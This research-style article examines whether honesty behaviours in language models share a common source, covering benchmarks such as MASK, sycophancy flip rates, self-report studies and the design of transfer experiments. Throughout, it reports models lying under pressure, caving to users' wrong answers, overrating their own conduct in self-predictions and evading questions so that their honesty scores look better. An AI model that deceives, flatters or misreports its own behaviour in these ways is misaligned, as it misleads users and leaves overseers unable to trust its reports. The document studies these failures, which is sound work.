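# Does training one honesty behaviour in a language model improve the others? Transfer among calibration, non-deception, sycophancy resistance and accurate self-report

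## The four honesty behaviours and the question of a common source

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Further training makes it an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Honesty in such a model loosely means that its statements about the world and itself match what it has reason to think. Researchers have measured four honesty behaviours. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Non-deception means not asserting what the model itself represents as false. Sycophancy resistance means keeping a supported answer or judgement when the user signals a different view. Accurate self-report means that the model's statements about its own answers, conduct, objectives or tendencies are true.

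Whether the four behaviours have a common source is an open question. If all four come from one disposition, training a model to admit uncertainty also makes it lie less under pressure. If they are separate skills, developers have to train and test each one, and a good calibration score is no evidence of whether the model lies.

Earlier work divides honesty differently. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) collects the definitions then in use. Some require only that a model not state what it does not believe, while others require that it be able to express in words whatever its internal states represent. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) uses the word to cover five overlapping ideas. The survey reduces these definitions to self-knowledge (the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't) and self-expression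 (it faithfully conveys what it knows). Calibration falls under self-knowledge, and tailoring an answer to the user's opinion is a failure of self-expression. This scheme groups behaviours by meaning and leaves open whether those in the same group improve or worsen together in actual models.

### Calibration and abstention

Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers 1932 and puts its confidence at 80%. Nobody can judge that one answer for calibration. The test is whether, among all the answers to which the model attaches 80%, about four in five turn out right. Two summary numbers are standard, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ buckets by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bucket $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bucket size:

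$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without buckets. It averages the squared distance between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathrm{acc}_i-\mathrm{conf}_i)^2$$

If a model answers five questions with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group, the first group has a calibration gap of 0.3 and the second has none, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the 90% answers contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the 60% answers contribute 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20, for an average of 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. That is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving 50% confidence every time. A second model with the same six right answers but 60% confidence on all ten has an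 ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence is useless for finding the four mistakes because it is the same for every answer.

Abstention, declining to answer when the model lacks the answer, is a cruder form of the same skill. For example, a model with no web access should say that it cannot know which films are the most watched on Netflix right now. The usual measure is the refusal rate on questions the model cannot answer. HoneSet, one of the benchmarks in the survey, contains only such questions, 930 in all, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Also measuring the refusal rate on answerable questions, where lower is better, guards against this. It is hard to tell which questions a given model can answer, because it may not have learned a fact that appears in its training text. The Idk benchmark addresses this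 by sampling several answers to each question from the model under test and counting the question as known only if enough of them are right.

### Non-deception and the MASK procedure

A calibrated model can still make statements that differ from its beliefs. For example, at a press officer's request, a model might draft a statement that US poverty in 2020 was below 5%, but correctly answer about 11% when asked plainly. To detect such cases at scale, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept the statement as true.

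Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, and the MASK benchmark uses a behavioural stand-in: the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a checkable truth value or number. The model first gets a pressure prompt, written by a person, that makes a false statement about the proposition convenient. It then gets a neutral question about the same proposition three times and, for yes/no propositions, two indirect questions that test whether the belief is consistent. A second language model records which version of the proposition each reply commits to. A program marks a lie where the statement made under pressure differs from the belief.

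The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), the share of examples without a lie. Evasive replies do not count as lies, and neither do cases where the neutral answers contradict one another, which count as "no belief". A model that evaded every pressure prompt would therefore score perfectly, so a rise in the score after training can mean more evasion without more candour. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They wrote intent into the scenarios rather than checking for it.

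### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate if its belief B matches the truth, and honest if its statement S matches B. The press officer's model was accurate but lied. A model that believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so whether or not a press officer is in the room, is wrong but honest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) applies the same distinction to confidence, so a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest if it asserts more than it has grounds for.

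Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used to train a model had a rank correlation of 0.87 with its accuracy and −0.60 with its honesty score. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their lying rates in the paper's main comparison ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because larger models pass the belief-consistency checks more often and a model without a consistent belief cannot be scored as lying. It is therefore safer to conclude only that knowing more did not make these models more honest.

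Many tests described as measuring honesty mostly reward knowledge, a criticism Ren and colleagues make of truthfulness benchmarks in general. Two such tests can rate the same models as honest simply because both give higher scores to models that know more, so a correlation between them does not establish that the honesty behaviours have a common source.

### Sycophancy resistance

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model says Canberra. The user replies that they are fairly sure it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. The usual measure of this is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user disagrees. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

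But when a model flips its answer, it can be correcting a mistake. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore distinguish unsupported yielding, where the model abandons a correct answer though the user has offered no new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer once someone supplies evidence. A model that never changes its answer avoids all unsupported yielding but fails at rational updating. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, so that every flip is a departure from something it demonstrably knows.

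The plain flip rate also lacks a control for answers that change without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) supplies one by replaying a question, the model's own answer and one scripted line from the user, then replaying the same transcript without that line and subtracting the second flip rate from the first. Without the line, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer in as many as 26% of cases on longer arithmetic problems, by a weighted count. On problems with a true answer, the method separated two kinds of flipping. When a user gave a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to rework the problem, and it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any written working, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

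In their tests on moral judgements, how far a model moved when the user stated the opposite opinion barely predicted how far it moved when the user merely challenged its answer. When the models replied freely, the two rankings of ten models had an average correlation of −0.01. With a yes/no format, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how one reads the two phrasings of the question. Either sycophancy resistance is more than one behaviour, or the test format strongly affects the measurements. In both cases, a lack of correlation between sycophancy and another honesty score is weak evidence that the underlying behaviours are unrelated.

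### Self-report accuracy

After the exchange about Canberra, the user asks whether the model changed its answer because it had learned something new. An accurate reply is that it had learned nothing new and gave in to the user. Accurate self-report is measured by how well the model's statements about itself match the record of what it did.

In some tests, the model is asked about one particular answer it gave. Ren and colleagues followed each of GPT-4o's replies to the MASK pressure prompts with a question that removed the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned role. Excluding evasive replies, GPT-4o's account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases. This result covers only one model, questioned immediately after each reply.

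Models do poorly on other tests, in which they must describe what they generally do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve model set-ups on nine behavioural evaluations, including caving to pushback and lying under pressure, and had each model predict its own rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at +0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour about as well, at +0.28. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject. Models also predicted rates of harmful conduct 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

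Other studies also suggest this. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models identified their own most common behaviour on everyday tasks 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random choice. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' self-rated caution correlated at −0.14 with human ratings of their caution. The models, years and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap between these results and GPT-4o's to the kind of question. Still, admitting to a particular lie and knowing one's habits look like different abilities, and an experiment that trains "self-report" may train only one of them.

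### Each without the others

By definition, a model can have some of the four behaviours without the others. A calibrated model, whose private probabilities match its hit rate, could still lie when cast as a sales agent, denying a product defect it considers 95% likely. A model that asserts only what it believes, but holds every belief at 99%, would be sincere and badly overconfident. It would show no lies on MASK, but each wrong answer would add 0.98 to the sum behind its Brier score, close to the worst possible. A third model could agree with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then admit, when asked, that it had caved. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the MASK follow-up, where it mostly reported its lies correctly after telling them.

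The definitions overlap in places. If the third model still represented Canberra as the right answer when it typed "Sydney", its caving was also a false assertion by MASK's definition. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that present new evidence, so that a changed statement does not reflect a changed belief. Likewise, a model that has an internal estimate of 60% but claims certainty is both miscalibrated and misstating its own estimate. Some agreement between scores would therefore arise from the definitions alone, even without a shared disposition.

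### One disposition, separate skills, or clusters

The clearest basis for the idea that a single disposition underlies the four behaviours is the account of training in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic. They argue that a model learns during its first training phase to simulate many characters, since predicting text means predicting the people who write it and the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely govern how the product behaves. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that output to that input, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

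Their main evidence is that narrow training can affect unrelated behaviour. Models trained to insert vulnerabilities when the user asked for ordinary code go on to express a wish to harm people. Models trained on the same code, with prompts that explicitly request the vulnerabilities, do not. On their account, the code matters less than what it implies about whoever wrote it. They apply this idea to honesty in one example. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential can train it to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't disclose them. They predict that training on the first reply, which is false, will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, but they report no test of this.

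If one disposition underlies all four honesty behaviours, scores on them should correlate positively across models, even after controlling for general ability. Training any one behaviour should improve the others relative to a matched control model, which gets the same amount and form of training without the honesty signal. Training a model to be dishonest in one way should also make it less honest in the others.

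The persona account does not quite imply that the four behaviours will improve together. Many people in the books and forums that models learn from are sincere but overconfident, so a character can be frank and badly calibrated. Training one trait should therefore change another only to the extent that the two go together in the characters a model has learned. Marks and colleagues also hold that a model's capabilities limit how well it can play a character, and a truthful character with no usable sense of its own uncertainty would stay miscalibrated. They describe how a model could even give a false answer without playing a character who lies. A model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, making the characters more truthful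 would not fix the false answer. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

On the separate-skills view, each failure has its own cause. Calibration requires a model to have access to its own uncertainty, while sycophancy comes from rewards for pleasing the user. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may have them but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The output is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. The first two call for better training signals and calibration, and the last calls for limits on the model's objectives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues warn that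 fixes may not carry over from one problem to another, but they base this on an analysis of causes and a survey of 50 benchmarks, not on a training experiment.

If this is right, correlations between the behaviours across models should shrink towards zero after adjusting for ability, and training one behaviour should leave the others at the control's level. Training could also do harm, because a model that learns to hold its ground against users may also resist evidence, which is the worry expressed in the title of Ma and colleagues' paper.

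On the mixed view, the behaviours form clusters, and the survey's old division suggests what those might be. Calibration and abstention both depend on a model's knowledge of what it knows, so training either should help the other. Lying under pressure and caving to a user both involve saying something other than what the model represents as true, so they might change together while calibration stays the same. Self-report accuracy would belong partly to each cluster. Blandfort and Pawar's models seem to have lacked knowledge of their own habits and also to have been biased in their own favour, and training might remove only the bias. Almost any uneven result could be read as clusters afterwards, so the mixed view makes a real prediction only if its holder names the clusters before seeing the transfer matrix, the table showing how training each behaviour affects each measured one.

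## How an experiment can tell one disposition from separate skills

Researchers can look for a common source of the four honesty behaviours in two ways. In the correlational design, they score many finished models on all four behaviours and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. In the interventional design, they train a model on one behaviour and measure what happens to the other three. The correlational design is easier because it needs no training and works even on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, but only the interventional design shows cause and effect.

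### Comparing many models

The researcher gives every model the same tests under the same settings and records the scores in a table, with one row per model and one column per test. For each pair of tests, the correlation coefficient r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fall exactly on a rising line, −1 when they fall exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. The number of models limits the evidence, because each model supplies only one point per pair of tests. Asking each model 3,000 questions instead of 300 makes its scores more precise but adds no points.

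*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* follows this design with 14 models. Its 3,000 questions concern invented people and places, events after a model's training data ended, facts probably too obscure for a model to have learned, and documents with the requested value blacked out. The restraint score is the share of replies that decline or hedge, and the calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error on the questions a model answered outright. The two scores correlated at 0.33 across the models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint (0.86) and middling calibration (0.58), while GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint (0.28) and the second-best calibration (0.63).

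General ability can create a correlation of this sort by itself, if abler models do better on both tests. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores x and y would correlate among models of equal ability a:

$$r_{xy\cdot a}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xa}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xa}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}}$$

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.5 with each other, and each correlates at 0.7 with ability. Their partial correlation, controlling for ability, is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, so ability explains nearly all of the agreement between them.

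Adjusting for ability only works if the ability measure separates the models. The 14 models also answered 259 easy questions whose answers were in a supplied document. They got 99.2% right, and no model made more than five errors. The researchers concluded that low honesty scores did not come from an inability to find a stated value in a short document. But differences that small could be chance, so they did not report a correlation between ability and honesty. They also did not use published scores on harder benchmarks, because many of those came from runs with reasoning or tools switched on. The correlation of 0.33 is therefore not adjusted for ability.

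### Few models and noisy tests

A correlation from 14 models is very uncertain. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval. It converts r to a quantity z whose standard error depends only on the number of models n:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.33 and n = 14, z is 0.34 and the standard error is 0.30. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.73. The paper's own interval, calculated by resampling the panel of models many times, runs from −0.20 to 0.67. Both intervals are compatible with no relation between restraint and calibration, and with a strong one, so the researchers say that their result does not establish independence.

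The same formula shows how many models a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z}\right)^2+3$$

models. For r = 0.3 that comes to about 85. With 14 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.69 for the study to have the same chance. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the models are independent of one another. The 14 models came from six developers, and models from one developer tend to share data and training methods. The four Claude models took the top four places on the paper's combined score.

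Noise in the tests also hides correlations. The reliability of a test is the correlation between its scores and those from an equally good repeat of it. If two tests have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the correlation one expects to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

If two behaviours have a true correlation of 0.6 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.3. The behaviours would then look only weakly related, and it would take about 85 models to detect even that correlation. A researcher can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the researcher assumes they are 0.4 when they are really 0.5, the same 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

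A noisy ability test creates the opposite error, because some of the correlation that remains after controlling for ability can still be due to ability. The two honesty tests in the earlier example correlated at 0.5 only because of ability. If the ability measure has a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with each honesty test drops from 0.7 to about 0.59, and the partial correlation between the two tests rises from 0.02 to 0.24.

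Measurements can be unreliable for several reasons. Two tests of the same component may disagree, as Huang and Zhang's two measures of sycophancy did when models replied freely. The scorer can also mislabel replies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, a rule-based program labelled each reply as declining, hedging, right or wrong. Two people who independently labelled a sample of 560 replies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's kappa with the final human labels was 0.41, or 0.67 for the simpler distinction between holding back and answering outright.

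Scorer errors that favour one family of models are worse than random ones because they can create a correlation between tests. In the human-checked sample, the program missed restraint and scored the average model about 14 points too low, but the shortfall was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the rest. If the same program had also scored the other honesty tests, a similar advantage could have raised the Claude models' scores on all of them. The same four Claude models ranked highest under the human labels, so the bias alone did not produce the ranking.

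### What honesty tests in schoolchildren showed

Psychologists faced the same problem with children nearly a century ago. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and secretly checked what the children did. In one test, pupils marked their own papers against an answer key, unaware that the researchers had already recorded their original answers.

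Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that the correlations between different honesty tests were low, so knowing that a child had cheated in one situation gave little help in predicting whether the child would cheat in another. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Philosophers later used the result to argue that situations determine conduct more than character does, and *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* names it as one of four studies on which that argument has largely rested.

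The low correlations have another possible explanation, which is that a single act is a poor measure of a general tendency. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their sum is

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With r = 0.2, five tests give a reliability of 0.56, ten give 0.71 and thirty-six give 0.90. Later studies of human behaviour fit this pattern. Single acts tend to correlate at about 0.1 to 0.3, but the psychologist Seymour Epstein found in 1979 that averages over many occasions are very consistent. Averages over two different sets of a few days often correlate at around 0.9.

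Suppose two honesty components have a true correlation of 0.6 across language models, and each has ten tests that correlate at 0.2 with one another. With one test per component, the expected correlation is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and a researcher needs more than 500 models to detect it. Summing the ten tests for each component raises the expected correlation to 0.43, and about 40 models are enough.

A reliable sum can still mix unrelated things, however. Imagine twenty tests in two groups of ten, where tests correlate at 0.6 within a group and at 0 between groups. The average correlation is 0.28, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.89, yet the tests measure two separate tendencies. To find this out one has to look at the pattern of the correlations. Maller, a psychologist, applied such a check to correlations between measures of several aspects of character in the 1930s, the tetrad difference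 criterion of Charles Spearman. If one common factor explains all the correlations among four tests, then

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}$$

apart from sampling error. With tests 1 and 2 from one invented group and tests 3 and 4 from the other, the left side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the right side is 0. One factor cannot produce that.

In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's results on schoolchildren. He argued that the children had a modest general tendency to resist temptation across situations, though it was not nearly strong enough to sort them into the honest and the dishonest. A study of language models that reports only low correlations between single tests would likewise leave open whether the models have a modest general tendency towards honesty.

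### Training one behaviour

A strong correlation between honesty behaviours, even across hundreds of models, would not show that training one improves another. A developer that cares about honesty may train its models separately to be calibrated, to avoid lying and to resist sycophancy, and they will then do well on all three even if none of the training carries over. Conversely, if every developer trained its models in much the same way, the models' scores would barely differ, and the correlations could be near zero even though training one behaviour would change the others.

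Models allow an experiment that nobody could run on the schoolchildren, because a researcher can make identical copies of a model and train them differently. To fill the abstention row of the transfer matrix:

1. Score the starting model on all four components, with test questions that will not appear in training.
2. Make two copies. Train one to answer questions it knows and to say "I don't know" to those it doesn't.
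3. Train the other copy, the matched control, for the same number of steps on the same questions in the same format, but with the model's ordinary answers and no lesson about abstaining.
4. Score both copies on all four components.
5. Subtract the control's scores from the trained copy's scores.

The researcher then does the same for each of the other components, with a new control each time. In symbols, let $B_j$ be the starting score on component j, $T_{ij}$ the score after training on component i, and $C_{ij}$ the score after the matching control training. The net gain is

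$$G_{ij}=(T_{ij}-B_j)-(C_{ij}-B_j)=T_{ij}-C_{ij}$$

The starting score cancels out, so a study with a good control could do without it, but it is useful for showing how much the control training changed scores by itself. The figures below are invented, and every score is out of 100. Abstention replaces calibration.

| Component | Before | After abstention training | After control training | Raw gain | Net gain |
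|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 40 | 80 | 44 | 40 | 36 |
| Non-deception | 60 | 70 | 67 | 10 | 3 |
| Sycophancy resistance | 50 | 56 | 55 | 6 | 1 |
| Self-report accuracy | 55 | 56 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

Abstention training raised non-deception by 10 points, a quarter of the gain on abstention itself, and sycophancy resistance by 6. But the control copy, which had no honesty training, gained 7 and 5 points on the same tests. The abstention lesson therefore accounts for only 3 points of the rise in non-deception, or 8% of the net gain on abstention. Without the control, abstention training would seem to improve honesty slightly in general. Ordinary training on short factual questions might explain the control's gains, by making the model answer more plainly and play along less with a role.

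Those 3 points could be due to chance. If the non-deception test has 1,000 questions, the difference between scores of 70 and 67 has a standard error of about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 7. Two training runs on the same data can also produce models with different scores, so a careful experiment repeats both the training and the control several times. The full matrix has twelve off-diagonal cells. If nothing transferred and each cell had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant.

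Filling every row also shows whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other, which a correlation cannot show because it is the same in both directions. Training a model to report its own errors might make it abstain more, because both require noticing a likely mistake, while training it to abstain might not improve its error reports. An experiment that trains only abstention would miss the transfer from error reporting to abstention.

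Published experiments often target one behaviour and measure only that one. Ren and colleagues, for example, tried two remedies for lying on two versions of Llama 2 and scored the results on their own benchmark, MASK. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 on the 13-billion one. The second remedy trained a small add-on that pushed the model's internal states towards those it has when a prompt asks for honesty. It raised the score by 6.6 points on the smaller model, less than the instruction did, and by 13.1 on the larger one. Neither experiment measured calibration, sycophancy or self-report, so they don't show whether the improvement transfers. An instruction like this is still a useful extra comparison for a transfer experiment, because it shows how much a model improves when simply asked.

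### Scores that rise because the model says less

A model that becomes more cautious across the board can improve on several honesty tests without becoming more truthful on any of them. This can easily happen on MASK, which counts only definite false statements as lies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model under pressure tells the truth in 40% of cases, lies in 40% and evades in 20%, for a score of 60. After training, it still tells the truth in 40% of cases but lies in 30% and evades in 30%. Its score rises to 70, the same increase as in the table.

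The published MASK results include a case of this problem. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered honestly in 13.9% of examples and lied in 13.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered honestly in 47.6% and lied in 26.6%. The small model therefore gets the better honesty score, 86.9 against 73.4, although the larger one told the truth more than three times as often. The remaining 73% of the small model's cases include evasions and questions on which it had no consistent belief, so caution does not explain all of them. Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power tend to be less honest. This correlation weakened but remained when they left out the cases without a belief. They found no correlation on a stricter version, which repeats each pressure prompt ten times and counts one lie as failure.

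Other tests have similar weaknesses. A model that is right 60% of the time can cut its expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.10 just by lowering its confidence on every answer from 90% to 70%. A model that adds "I may have got this wrong" to every answer will appear to admit all its errors if the test includes only wrong answers. A sycophancy test can't detect a model giving in to the user if the model never commits to an answer.

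*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* has this kind of overlap between its restraint score and a second score, the share of replies that avoid an outright false answer. The two scores differ only by the share of outright correct answers. On half of the 3,000 questions a correct answer is impossible, because the thing asked about does not exist or the document does not contain the value, so every model gets the same mark on both scores. Across the 14 models, the two scores correlate at 0.99. The paper notes this overlap, but a reader who saw the scores under the names "restraint" and "hallucination resistance" could take the correlation for strong evidence of a shared disposition.

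The matched control in the invented experiment does not remove this problem. Unlike control training, abstention training teaches a model to decline, so subtracting the control's result does not remove any extra declining under pressure. The net gain of 3 points could consist entirely of evasions. To address this, the experiment could report the shares of honest, false and evasive replies separately, as Ren and colleagues do for each model. It could also add a third copy of the model, trained on just as many "I don't know" replies but with the replies attached to questions at random. If that copy also gains 3 points on non-deception, the gain comes from declining more often, not from the model recognising what it doesn't know.

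A further check is to include questions that a model should answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* included 259 easy questions that used the same documents as the blacked-out ones, with the missing value put back. In 95.8% of the matched pairs, the models held back when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was there, which blanket refusal cannot produce. The questions on invented things, recent events and obscure facts had no matched versions, so high restraint scores on them could still partly reflect a habit of refusing.

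### From transfer to a disposition

An experiment might pass all of these checks and show that training a model to abstain also makes it lie less, by giving more true answers. The model may still have no general disposition to be honest. Both tests may draw on a skill that has little to do with honesty, such as reading questions carefully. The training data may also contain examples of the other behaviour that no one noticed. For example, if some abstention examples show a user insisting on an answer and the model politely declining, they also train the model to resist pressure, so an improvement on the sycophancy test is partly the result of direct training. Transfer between calibration and abstention is especially weak evidence of a general disposition, since both depend on a model's knowledge of what it knows.

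If a single disposition underlies these behaviours, the gains should appear in every row of the matrix. They should hold on tests that look nothing like the training data and that penalise needless refusals, and they should remain when examples of the other behaviours are removed from the training data. If only calibration and abstention improve together, or if the gains vanish when the question format changes, a shared skill explains the results as well as a shared disposition does, and with fewer assumptions.

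A lack of transfer is also hard to interpret. A model trained to say "I don't know" only on one-line trivia questions may learn a rule about trivia questions, without the training affecting any wider tendencies it has. An experiment can distinguish this from independent skills by first checking whether the training improves results on other tests of the same behaviour. If a model that abstains on trivia still invents citations when asked for a legal brief, it has not learned to abstain in general, and its unchanged MASK score is not evidence about whether abstention and non-deception share a source.

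## Do honesty scores rise and fall together across models?

Apart from OpenAI's correlations over 33 alignment tests, the correlational evidence on honesty comes mostly from small studies of 9 to 14 models each. These studies rarely cover more than two of the four components, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers built the tests.

### Restraint and calibration in 14 models

The most recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (September 2026), combines restraint (declining or hedging), hallucination resistance (avoiding outright false answers) and calibration into an Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ). The 14 models answered the 3,000 questions with reasoning switched off, so they did not first work through them in writing.

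The correlation between restraint and calibration is 0.33, but only 0.17 when calculated from the models' ranks. Even this weak relation mostly reflects the higher scores of Anthropic's four Claude models. Their restraint scores are between 0.74 and 0.86, against an average of 0.41 for the other ten models, and their average calibration is 0.63, against 0.44. Among the other ten, the published scores give a correlation of −0.33, though with so few models the interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.37. A shared disposition could explain why the Claude models did better on both measures, but so could separate training for each behaviour. The scoring program's bias in favour of the Claude models also widened the gap between them and the others.

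Individual models show every combination of the two scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku holds back far more often than GPT-5.4-mini but is slightly worse calibrated. Claude 5 Sonnet is high on both scores, and GPT-4o mini is low on both.

The calibration score covers only the questions a model chose to answer, so these comparisons are less direct than they look. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 420 of the 3,000 questions outright and got about 20% of those right. GPT-5.4-mini answered about 2,160 and got about 12% right. On questions this hard, a good calibration score mostly requires a model to state low confidence in the answers it gives. Only Claude 5 Sonnet came close to doing this, with an average gap of 14 points between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best score of the 14 models, with an average gap of 37 points. When the researchers gave the four kinds of question equal weight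 in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet dropped from first to fourth on EHQ.

Leaving refusals out of the calibration score also matters. After each reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and to report 0 if it hadn't answered. The share of refusals after which a model did so ranged from 7% to 80%. Some models reported figures such as 95%, plausibly as their confidence in the decision to refuse. Including refusals would have lowered Claude 5 Sonnet's calibration score by 0.145 and raised Nova Micro's by 0.225. Shifts of that size could easily change a correlation across 14 models.

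The correlation of 0.99 between restraint and hallucination resistance arises largely because one score contains the other. If a model gives C correct and W wrong outright answers in n replies, then

$$\text{restraint}=1-\frac{C+W}{n},\qquad \text{hallucination resistance}=1-\frac{W}{n},$$

and the second score exceeds the first by exactly C/n. GPT-4o, for example, scores 0.376 and 0.503, and the difference of 0.127 is its share of correct outright answers. Correct answers were rare because the researchers chose questions that models should be unable to answer. They made up 23.6% of replies on obscure facts, 4.8% on recent events and none on the other two kinds of question. With more answerable questions, the two scores could come apart. EHQ itself gives 30% of its weight to restraint, 45% to hallucination resistance and 25% to calibration. By the identity above, this equals 0.75 × restraint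 + 0.45 × C/n + 0.25 × calibration, so a model's overall rank depends mainly on how often it holds back.

The researchers do not treat the weak correlation as evidence of independence, and errors by the scoring program add to the uncertainty. When people had labelled a reply as declining or hedging, the program classed it as an outright answer 23% of the time. Each such error lowers the restraint score and wrongly adds a reply to the calibration score.

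Even a precise correlation from this study would cover only two closely related behaviours, because it does not test lying under pressure, sycophancy or accurate self-report.

### Different kinds of missing knowledge

The same study suggests that abstention is more than one behaviour. Three of its four kinds of question cover invented things, recent events and obscure facts, and test the limits of what a model has learned. The fourth uses documents with a value blacked out, and tests whether the model notices that information is missing from a text.

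Across the 14 models, EHQ scores on the first three kinds correlated strongly with one another, at 0.95 between invented things and recent events, 0.91 between invented things and obscure facts, and 0.82 between recent events and obscure facts. Scores on the blacked-out documents correlated with the other three at −0.14, −0.21 and 0.02. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh.

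One explanation is that a model needs to judge its own memory to say it has never heard of an institute, but only needs to read carefully to notice that a contract leaves out a price. If so, a company choosing a model to answer questions about company files would learn little from how well the model avoids inventing citations.

The low correlations might also come from the test, because scores that barely vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. Models differed least on the documents, and in the matched pairs they held back 96.6% of the time when the value was missing. The intervals are also wide, and one runs from −0.59 to 0.39. The high correlations are uncertain because a general habit of refusing could have raised a model's scores on the other three kinds together. The matched pairs rule out that explanation only for the documents.

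### Three dimensions of honesty in older models

*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, covers more of the four components, but its models are now long out of date. It tested nine models on ten scenarios and grouped the results into three dimensions.

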